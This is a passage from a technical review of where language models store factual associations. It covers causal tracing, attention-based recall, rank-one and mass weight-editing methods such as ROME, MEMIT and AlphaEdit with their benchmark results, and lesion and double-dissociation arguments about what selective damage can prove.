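Benz and colleagues give an example in which the layer identified by tracing changes even though the stored fact cannot have moved. In GPT-2 XL, tracing identified layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and GPT-2 processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. Every vector and MLP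 output at those words was therefore identical in the clean runs, so the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from the words after the subject or from the random noise. Benz and colleagues tried only a few hand-picked prompts, so they don't show how often this happens.

### From the subject to the answer

Weight edits outside the traced location can also change a fact, which prompted Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how information travels during recall. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple".

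Only attention moves information between tokens, and it can be blocked selectively by setting the attention score between the last token and an earlier one to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero after the softmax. Attention was blocked over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in a single layer could pass through a neighbouring one.

When the last token could not attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. The relation mattered at earlier layers than the subject whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first. Based on these and further experiments, Geva and colleagues describe recall as a sequence of three steps.

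**Enrichment of the subject.** The early layers add many of the subject's properties to the vector at its last token. If the relation comes later in the prompt, it can't affect which properties are added. Geva and colleagues projected this vector onto the vocabulary and found tokens such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" for "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2. They scored each vector by the share of its top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, while the average embedding of the subject's tokens scored 4.1% in GPT-2.

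They then set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at that token. Removing early MLP outputs reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, and removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. However, the score counts related words, which may include words that often appear near a name but aren't facts about it.

The attention-blocking results indicate that information from words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the last token before information from the subject does.

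Attention from the last token to the enriched subject representation extracts the requested property. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever a layer's output at the last token, projected onto the vocabulary, ranked the model's final answer first. At least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of prompts, and at least one MLP layer did so for 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the rate for attention layers to 30.2%.

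The heads can extract an answer that does not stand out in the subject's vector. When an extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector but first in attention's output. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention layers subject vectors from early in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

Some attention heads also store facts in their weights. Geva and colleagues combined each head's value and output matrices with the embeddings to see which tokens the head would promote if it received a given token's embedding directly. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the correct answer was among the top ten tokens that a head promoted for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads. The method is approximate because a head in a running model receives enriched vectors,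 not raw embeddings, but the finding agrees with Nichani and colleagues' result that attention matrices can store facts. A model may store part of an association in early MLP layers and part in later attention heads.

### Partial answers that add up

Selecting the right property is also less precise than the three steps suggest. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) tested the open model Pythia-2.8b on 106 prompts covering ten relations. They used direct logit attribution, which multiplies one component's output by the unembedding matrix to estimate how much that component directly adds to each token's score. They also split each attention head's contribution by the input token it came from.

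For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four sources of support for "Italy":

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote its properties, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLP layers at the last token promote many countries, again without favouring Italy.

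Some subject heads promote properties that are irrelevant to the prompt. One raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. This effect is visible in the model's rankings. When prompted for the Colosseum's country, the model ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

An invented example shows how two incomplete contributions can produce a confident answer:

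| Invented additions to the score | Italy | Rome | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only candidates, the softmax would give Italy 81%. Without the relation heads, Italy and Rome would tie at 48% each. But if the model only has to choose among the three countries, Italy gets 91% with or without the relation heads, because those heads add the same amount to every country's logit. Removing them would therefore damage open question answering but not multiple choice. An experimenter could mistake this for evidence that the model stores the fact in a different place for each task, even though both tasks use the same stored fact.

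Chughtai and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. They didn't measure how much each mechanism matters overall, and they acknowledge that the line between mixed heads and the other types is partly arbitrary. Direct attribution also misses the effects a component has by changing the input to later layers. It can show that MLP layers at the last token don't favour Italy, but it misses what earlier MLP layers contribute at the subject tokens.

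### Looking inside the lookup

The early MLP layers remain the hardest part to explain. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B looks up which of three sports an athlete plays. They used the names of 1,500 athletes, which are useful because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies Michael Jordan.

They first reduced the lookup to a small part of the network. The first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. Five early MLP layers then process the combined vector, and a linear classifier can read the sport from the result. This reduced model, without the other early components, still recalled the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

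Their attempt to explain the five MLP layers mostly failed. The evidence contradicted the hypothesis that individual neurons detect a full name and write the sport in a single step. The neurons that wrote the sport already received inputs that depended on the combination of names, so earlier neurons must have done some of the combining. The evidence also contradicted the pure form of a second hypothesis, in which the first few layers turn each name into an arbitrary code that later layers look up. A classifier would perform at chance on such codes, but its accuracy rose steadily through those layers. The team could not assign the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer.

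Nanda and colleagues suspect that there may be no simpler explanation. Knowing one athlete's sport is almost no help in predicting another's, so there is little benefit in a model learning to store these facts in an orderly way. Their failure to find a simpler explanation is evidence for this but not proof, since they had 1,500 facts to explain the behaviour of about 50,000 neurons, which also do other work. It does suggest that an intervention meant to remove one athlete's sport will have to change weights that other facts also use.

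### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models included Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, and versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The tests used 100 facts that each model answered correctly. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, causal tracing again showed high effects in the early MLP layers at the subject's last token. In the Qwen models, early attention layers at that token also had high effects.

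The severing test gave a different result. In the layers where the effects were most concentrated, Choe and colleagues held either the attention or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values and measured how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Drop when severing attention | Drop when severing MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
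| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the MLP layers matter most in every model, including Qwen. The researchers suspected that severing doesn't fully suppress attention, so they also set outputs to zero at the subject's last token, five layers at a time, and counted how many related words the model still produced. Zeroing early attention outputs greatly reduced that number in most Qwen models. They conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers. However, Llama 3.2 3B also depended on early attention in this test, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of Qwen gave inconsistent results, so the difference doesn't hold for every model in each family.

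The Pythia study suggests another explanation that fits all three tests, which is that early attention assembles a name from its tokens and the MLP layers then look it up. In that case, restoring attention's output would help recall, and zeroing it would leave the MLP layers with only part of the name to look up. Severing attention after restoring a clean state would do little, because that state would already contain the assembled name. Qwen's facts could then be in its MLP layers. Single-token subjects would provide a test, because they need no assembly, so blocking early attention should impair recall of facts about them much less.

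## Rewriting a fact by editing a weight matrix

Causal tracing points to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name, but it only copies activations, without changing weights. If those layers store facts, editing their weights should be able to change a fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats one layer's output matrix as an associative memory and replaces the value stored for one key.

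### The ROME update as least squares

Let $W$ be the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ of the chosen layer. The columns of $K$ are the keys the matrix already responds to, and the columns of $V$ are their values. ROME assumes that training has left $W$ at the least-squares solution, the matrix that minimizes the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition that this matrix satisfies:

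$$WC = VK^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ has to return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ while fitting the old pairs as closely as it can:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \tfrac12\|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The constraint adds one term to the earlier condition, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers:

$$\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

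Subtracting the first condition from the second removes $V$, which nobody knows for a real model, and leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ gives the update, and substituting that into the constraint gives $\Lambda$:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edit adds a rank-one matrix to $W$. This matrix takes the dot product of its input with $C^{-1}k_*$ and outputs a multiple of $v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the new value and the value $W$ originally returned for $k_*$.

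Take $W$ and $C$ both equal to the two-by-two identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and let $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (0,1)$. The gap is $(-1, 1)$, the denominator is 1, and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$, which is at right angles to it, still returns $(0,1)$. But the unit key at 45 degrees to both, $(0.71, 0.71)$, used to return itself and now returns $(0, 1.41)$. So an edit also changes the output for any subject whose key resembles the edited one.

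In the least-squares edit, the matrix $C$ reduces this damage for common keys but can increase it for rare ones. Suppose the old keys were $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and nine copies of the key at 45 degrees. The rows of $C$ are then $(5.5, 4.5)$ and $(4.5, 5.5)$, and the edited matrix has rows $(0, 0.82)$ and $(1, 0.18)$. The output for the 45-degree key moves by 0.13 times the gap, down from 0.71 times in the first edit. But the output for the rare key $(0,1)$, which the first edit didn't change, now moves by 0.82 times the gap in the opposite direction.

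Since $K$ is also unknown in a real model, Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the layer's activations on Wikipedia text.

### Where the key and the value come from

Suppose the goal is to make the model complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris". To get the key, ROME runs the model on 50 short texts, each a random sequence of 2 to 10 tokens followed by "Space Needle", and records the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the name. It then averages the activations, because they depend partly on the words before the name.

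The procedure finds the value by gradient descent. It keeps all the weights fixed, replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector, and adjusts the vector to raise the probability of "Paris". A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

This procedure can set each of the 1,600 entries in GPT-2 XL's value vector to whatever number helps the later layers produce the desired answer. It never looks up how the model already represents "Paris".

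### Editing thousands of facts

ROME's exact constraint handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which can add thousands of facts at once. It treats the new facts as extra pairs to fit alongside the old ones. If the new keys are the columns of $K_1$ and the gaps between new and current values are the columns of $R$, the least-squares solution is

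$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over a sample of text, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old associations count.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main difference between ROME and MEMIT as ROME enforcing the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT only minimizes its error. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the output for $(1,0)$ only halfway, to $(0.5, 0.5)$, because it gives the old and new associations equal weight.

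MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first uses gradient descent to find a change to the residual stream after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change, then reruns the model because the later layers now receive different inputs. It then edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest, so each layer contributes roughly a sixth of the total.

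*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects existing knowledge by restricting the directions that an edit can read. It collects a sample of keys $K_0$ whose outputs should stay the same and finds the directions that none of them uses, which are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalues that are numerically zero. A matrix $P$ projects onto those directions, so $PK_0 = 0$. Every update has the form $\Delta P$, which means that

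$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

for any $\Delta$. The method then picks the $\Delta$ that best fits the new facts, with penalties for disturbing earlier edits and for large changes.

In the two-dimensional example, protecting the 45-degree key leaves only the direction $(1,-1)$ free. Without the penalty on size, the edited matrix has rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The output for the 45-degree key is unchanged, but the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have swapped values. If the sample also contained $(0,1)$, no direction would be free and no edit would be possible. The method guarantees unchanged outputs only for the keys in the sample and their linear combinations.

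### How well the edits work

Researchers usually test these methods on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built for ROME. Each record specifies a false edit, such as moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects that share the original object, such as other places in Seattle, and is the share for which the model still gives the true object the higher probability.

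The single-edit results below come from Meng and colleagues, and the results for 10,000 edits come from the MEMIT experiments. The AlphaEdit figures come from *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), in which Suresh and Hariharan reran the original code and closely matched the published scores on these three measures.

| Model and method | Number of edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
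|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 1 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 99.8% | 96.1% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 0 | 7.8% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
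| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

A single ROME edit carries over to new wordings and does little harm to neighbouring facts. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-2 XL also scored 100% on efficacy, but only 40.4% on neighbourhood. Limiting the size of the weight changes raised the neighbourhood score to 70.3%, but the paraphrase score was 48.7%.

ROME performed well on GPT-J for up to 10 successive edits, but its scores started to fall at 32. After 10,000 edits, all three scores were about 50%, the same as choosing between the two objects at random. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT's neighbourhood score also falls steadily when it edits facts one after another, although ROME forgets almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT.

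MEMIT also did well on zsRE, a set of questions about real facts, scored only on the model's top answer. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J correctly answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of rephrased ones, up from about 26% for both. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. But as the ROME paper points out, random unrelated questions are a poor test of damage, because an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects.

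AlphaEdit's guarantee is narrow. Its neighbourhood score on Llama 3 8B fell by about 20 points after 2,000 edits, presumably because the keys of many neighbouring subjects had components in directions that the method treated as free to edit.

Suresh and Hariharan then continued editing well beyond the 3,000 edits in the original tests. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 50% in all four models they tried. At 10,000, it had recovered to 97.8% in GPT-J, but they could not tell whether the recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the same 10,000 edits.

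They also found that AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B, but only 45% on Gemma 2 2B and 49% on Phi-3. Gemma 2 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which they think may distort the edit. Phi-3's test results were nearly random even before editing, so its score is weak evidence about the method.

All three CounterFact scores compare only two candidate answers, so a model can score well without writing coherent text. In the reproduction, edited models often produced incoherent text despite high scores. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or a fault in the text-generation code caused this.

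### From a working edit to a storage site

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence for localization. They tried edits at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL and found that edits worked best at the last token of the subject. Performance on paraphrases peaked at layer 18, among the middle layers where causal tracing had found large effects.

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an edit can change a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose layer 5 responds to "France" by adding a vector $p$ that leads to "Paris", and a researcher edits layer 8 to add $r - p$ for the same key, where $r$ leads to "Rome". Layer 5 still adds $p$, but the two contributions sum to $r$, so the later layers produce "Rome".

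Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layers that matter most in tracing a particular fact are also the best ones for editing it. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP outputs, five neighbouring layers at a time, to get a tracing effect for each layer. They then used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine different layers and scored the result by

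$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false object. The score is 1 if the edit raises that probability all the way to 100%.

Edits generally did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, although they should if a successful edit has to replace the stored fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

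A ceiling effect could partly explain this. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and set other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

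The clearest positive result came from a task called Fact Forcing, which adds noise to the subject's embeddings, as causal tracing does, then edits the weights so that the model gives the true answer anyway. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect explained about 3 more points of variance here, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. The relation was statistically significant but far too weak to help choose a layer. It makes sense that it appeared here, because Fact Forcing and causal tracing both supply information that the noise removed, whereas an ordinary edit has to override information that is still there.

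These results don't contradict the averages that Meng and colleagues reported. Middle layers can be the best place to edit in general even if tracing a particular fact doesn't predict the best layer for editing it. The near-zero correlation also doesn't show that facts have no specific location in the weights, because tracing locates states, not weights. Hase and colleagues suggest another explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Under either explanation, a successful edit at a layer is not evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

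### Random locations can work just as well

The usual control for a localization claim is to make the same change at a random location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that this control can mislead if the method for making the change favours the chosen location. They studied truthfulness rather than the recall of a particular fact, testing whether attention heads control it in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

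They began with an existing method that trains a classifier on each head's output, selects the 16 heads that best distinguish true answers from false ones, and shifts each selected head's output by its average difference between true and false answers. The selected heads did much better than random sets of 16, with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$, which looks like strong evidence for localization.

However, the classifier and the shift depended on the same activations, so a head whose output separates true from false answers poorly also gets a noisy, ineffective shift. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced the shift with an edit optimized for each set of heads. They trained a rank-one change to each layer's attention output matrix to make true answers more probable than false ones, and restricted the change to act only through the chosen heads. Editing through the selected heads now worked about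 as well as the same kind of training without that restriction, but editing through random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well.

They then optimized edits for 24 randomly chosen single heads, and five of these edits matched the unrestricted training. None of the five heads had high classifier accuracy. Since several heads can each produce the whole effect, a head's ability to produce it doesn't show that the model represents truthfulness there.

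Two features of the experiment limit how far this extends to facts. Truthfulness is a broad behaviour that training could plausibly change from many places, whereas a fact edit must change one subject and leave its neighbours unchanged. The single-head edits were also not fully confined to one head, because the strength of each edit could depend on the outputs of all the heads in the layer. The lesson still applies to ROME, because its value vector is also found by optimization. A fair test of a location would optimize edits of the same size at other locations and compare their paraphrase and neighbourhood scores too.

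### What defenders of localization can still claim

ROME's edits show that the output matrix of a single MLP layer can store a new association that works across different wordings, whether or not that matrix held the original fact.

The location of the edit also matters to some extent. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that, on average, ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens. When Meng and colleagues edited late attention layers instead, the model repeated the new object without applying it properly to other prompts. These comparisons would be stronger if the method had been optimized equally well for every location, but they fit the view that middle MLP layers add a subject's properties to the residual stream.

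Defenders can also rely on evidence other than edits. Wang and Veitch say the strongest standard for localization would be showing that a location is unique, or at least necessary. Finding another place where an edit works shows that the first location isn't the only place to edit the fact, but it doesn't show that the model could recall the original fact without that location. Testing that requires removing the location and measuring recall.

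### Does an edit overwrite the old fact?

If ROME replaced the original fact, deleting some of the edited weights should not bring it back. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by training a mask that sets some weights in the edited matrix to zero. This removes both the edit's change to those weights and their original values.

They trained a single mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits covering ten relations, applying it to each edit's own matrix. The training loss favored a mask that made the original object more probable than the new one, deleted no more than about 10% of the weights, and kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. For MEMIT, they added 1,000 facts as a batch and masked only the last edited layer. They counted an edit as reversed if the masked model gave the original object a higher probability than the new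 one.

| Edits and model | Weights deleted | Training edits reversed | Test edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

Each row has its own mask, which reversed over 80% of the edits it was trained on and about 70% or more of the unseen ones. Without a mask, the edited models preferred the original object at most 7.2% of the time. For relations that were not in the training data, the ROME masks reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama.

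A mask trained on other facts could not have learned the answers to the test facts, so the edited models must have kept at least some information about them. Comparing the probabilities of the true and false objects is a lenient test, because the false object is usually less probable before the edit, and weakening the edit could be enough to make it less probable again. On a stricter measure, the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's between 60% and 78% of the time for unseen edits.

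Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old knowledge without overwriting it. They split the score for the answer into contributions from each layer, and found that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL increased the edited MLP layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55. The contributions of later attention layers then rose sharply, while later MLP layers behaved much as they had for the original fact. They call this pattern overattention. The mask largely removed it, and they believe it is how the edit keeps the original fact from reaching the output.

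In another test, they kept the mask in place while ROME calculated its edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which they took to show that edits need the masked weights. That conclusion is too strong, because more than a third of the edits still succeeded. They also compared the result only with ordinary editing, so the test doesn't show how much the success rate would fall if a random mask deleted the same number of weights.

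The evidence that old knowledge survives is stronger than the evidence for how the edit suppresses it. ROME changes one matrix and leaves every other layer's weights unchanged, so any part of the fact stored elsewhere must still be there, though the edited layer may have lost its own part. Overattention may be a normal result of a very strong signal at the subject, since the model uses attention to move that information to the last token.

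Only 18% of the weights that the mask deleted in GPT-2 XL were ones that ROME had changed greatly. Deleting the 30% of weights with the largest changes also reversed over 90% of edits. When the researchers instead deleted whole rows or columns, based on their size or activity, they had to remove 90% to 100% of the matrix to get the same result, so even an edit to a single matrix is spread widely within it.

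### Edits that reach too little and too much

Changing a fact should also change what follows from it. If an edit makes Lyon the capital of France, the model should also answer "France" when asked which country has Lyon as its capital. ROME and MEMIT treat each direction separately. An edit that changes who runs Apple in prompts beginning with "Tim Cook" doesn't change how the model completes "The CEO of Apple is", so correcting both takes two edits.

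Holmov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which edits failed to reach related facts, and argue that suppression explains these failures. If an edit only blocks one route to the old answer, the model can still use the original knowledge to answer other questions. But the update formula predicts the same failure even if the edit overwrites stored knowledge. The edit changes the output for the "Tim Cook" key, and a prompt about Apple produces a different key, so the edit has little effect on it. If the model stores the two directions of the fact in different weights, overwriting one would leave the other intact. The failure is therefore consistent with suppression but is not good evidence for it.

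Edits can also affect far more than their target. On average, a single ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). In one extreme case it rose to nearly 22 million, and the mask brought it down to 55. The average rise was much smaller in Llama 3.2, from 9.46 to 9.59, and MEMIT barely changed GPT-2 XL's perplexity.

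The update formula explains how this damage can reach other subjects. For any key $k$, the edit adds

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

to the layer's output. Every subject with some overlap therefore moves along the same direction, but by a different amount, which changes the positions of their vectors relative to one another. Later layers learned to read the old arrangement. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives damage to surrounding representations its name and studies it in models trained on a synthetic knowledge graph, where the relations among the facts are known.

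Overlap between keys also limits what researchers can infer from selective edits about where a model stores facts. An edit to one fact may harm a second because their subjects have similar keys, even if the model stored the second fact in another layer. If the second fact is unaffected, the two keys may overlap little in the edited layer, and the result doesn't show whether the model stored either fact there.

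## What a selective effect can and cannot prove

Removing part X of a model can harm task A but spare task B even when both tasks use exactly the same neurons. This selective effect therefore doesn't prove that the model stores whatever A needs in X.

### One pool of neurons, two tasks

Suppose a model has 1,000 interchangeable neurons, and task A needs at least 80% of them intact while task B needs only 40%. Removing any 300 leaves 70%, so A fails and B survives. Removing a different 300 instead, with no overlap, has the same effect. Inferring location from these results would place A in both sets, even though the neurons are interchangeable. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this kind of selective effect to a knee injury that stops someone from running but not from walking.

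No removal from this pool can harm B and spare A, which is why neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation. A double dissociation proves that at least two quantities are involved only if one task's score is higher after the second injury than after the first, while the other task's score is lower. It isn't enough for A to be the worse task after one injury and B after the other.

For example, suppose a light injury leaves the score on task A at 50% and on task B at 75%, and a heavy one leaves A at 40% and B at 10%. The lower score is now on B instead of A, but both scores fell as the damage grew, so the two tasks could still share one resource that they use in different ways. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, discusses this pattern as a "resource artefact".

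### A double dissociation without separate stores

Two patients with reading disorders, PW and CAV, had opposite difficulties. PW correctly read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. The traditional explanation is that the brain has a separate component for each kind of word. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined this kind of double dissociation in a neural network without such components.

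The network comes from *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). It turns a word's letters into a meaning, represented by 98 features such as "soft" or "living", and then turns that meaning into a pronunciation. A direct pathway runs from letters to meaning through a small middle layer. A second pathway loops from the meaning units to a set of "clean-up" units and back, pulling a rough pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word.

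The network learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words in pairs such as "rope" and "role". The concrete words had 18.2 features on average, and the abstract words 4.7. Plaut and Shallice then damaged each set of connections 50 times at each of nine levels of severity. Two of the averages show the reversal:

| Damage | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pathway, from letters to the middle layer (severity 0.2) | 52.7% | 25.4% |
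| Clean-up pathway, from meaning to the clean-up units (severity 0.7) | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Words with many features depend more on the clean-up pathway, and words with few features depend more on the direct one. The reversal occurred only when the damage was severe. Below a severity of 0.5, damage to the clean-up pathway did not affect the two kinds of word significantly differently.

The two scores move in opposite directions between the rows, so the proof applies. The two quantities are the conditions of the direct and clean-up pathways, but both kinds of word use both pathways. Plaut's result therefore shows that a double dissociation does not imply a separate store for each task, though it still implies two quantities.

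Bullinaria thinks the dispute is mostly about whether to call the two pathways modules. He and Nick Chater had argued that a fully distributed network, without such pathways, produces only single dissociations. They found apparent double dissociations in small networks, but these disappeared as the networks grew. With few hidden units, deleting a single one can change an answer, so each unit acts as a small module.

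Chance can also produce both halves of a double dissociation. Malharin and colleagues trained ten simpler networks on a similar task, made ten copies of each, and randomly deleted between 10% and 80% of the connections from letters to meaning. Most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words, even though the damage had the same location and size. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe such cases as the tails of a bell curve. This objection is serious for a pair of patients picked from many, but weaker against Plaut and Shallice's averages over 50 lesions.

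### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, and ran three video games on it. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 or so stopped one or two games. Some removals stopped only Donkey Kong and others only Space Invaders, which is a double dissociation between games. Yet Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor grossly misleading, because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game.

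Donkey Kong cannot start without those transistors, but the experiment shows that we can't infer what a part does from which tasks need it. A neuron needed by only one of six tested tasks may likewise perform a general operation that the other five don't use.

A language model tolerates far more damage than this chip, so the proportions wouldn't apply to it. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the processor repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game. Their suggestion supports testing language models on tasks that differ in only one step.

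Dissociations can still count against a specific theory. Chater gives the example of patients who can read familiar words but not invented ones. This is only a single dissociation, but some network models of reading have trouble explaining it. He objects to treating double dissociation as a general rule for discovering structure.

### Activations outside the normal range

Setting a component's output to zero in a language model creates two further problems. It removes the part of the output that is the same for every prompt, along with the information about the current prompt. It also gives later layers inputs of a kind that never occurred in training.

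Zeroing a component can change the rest of the residual stream through normalization. Many models divide the stream by its root-mean-square size before passing it to a layer. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), and one component supplies the 4 for every prompt. Normalization gives (0.85, 1.13). If a researcher zeroes the component, the stream becomes (3, 0), which normalizes to (1.41, 0). The first entry is now two thirds larger, although the researcher removed only the second. A task could fail for this reason even though the component carried no information about any prompt.

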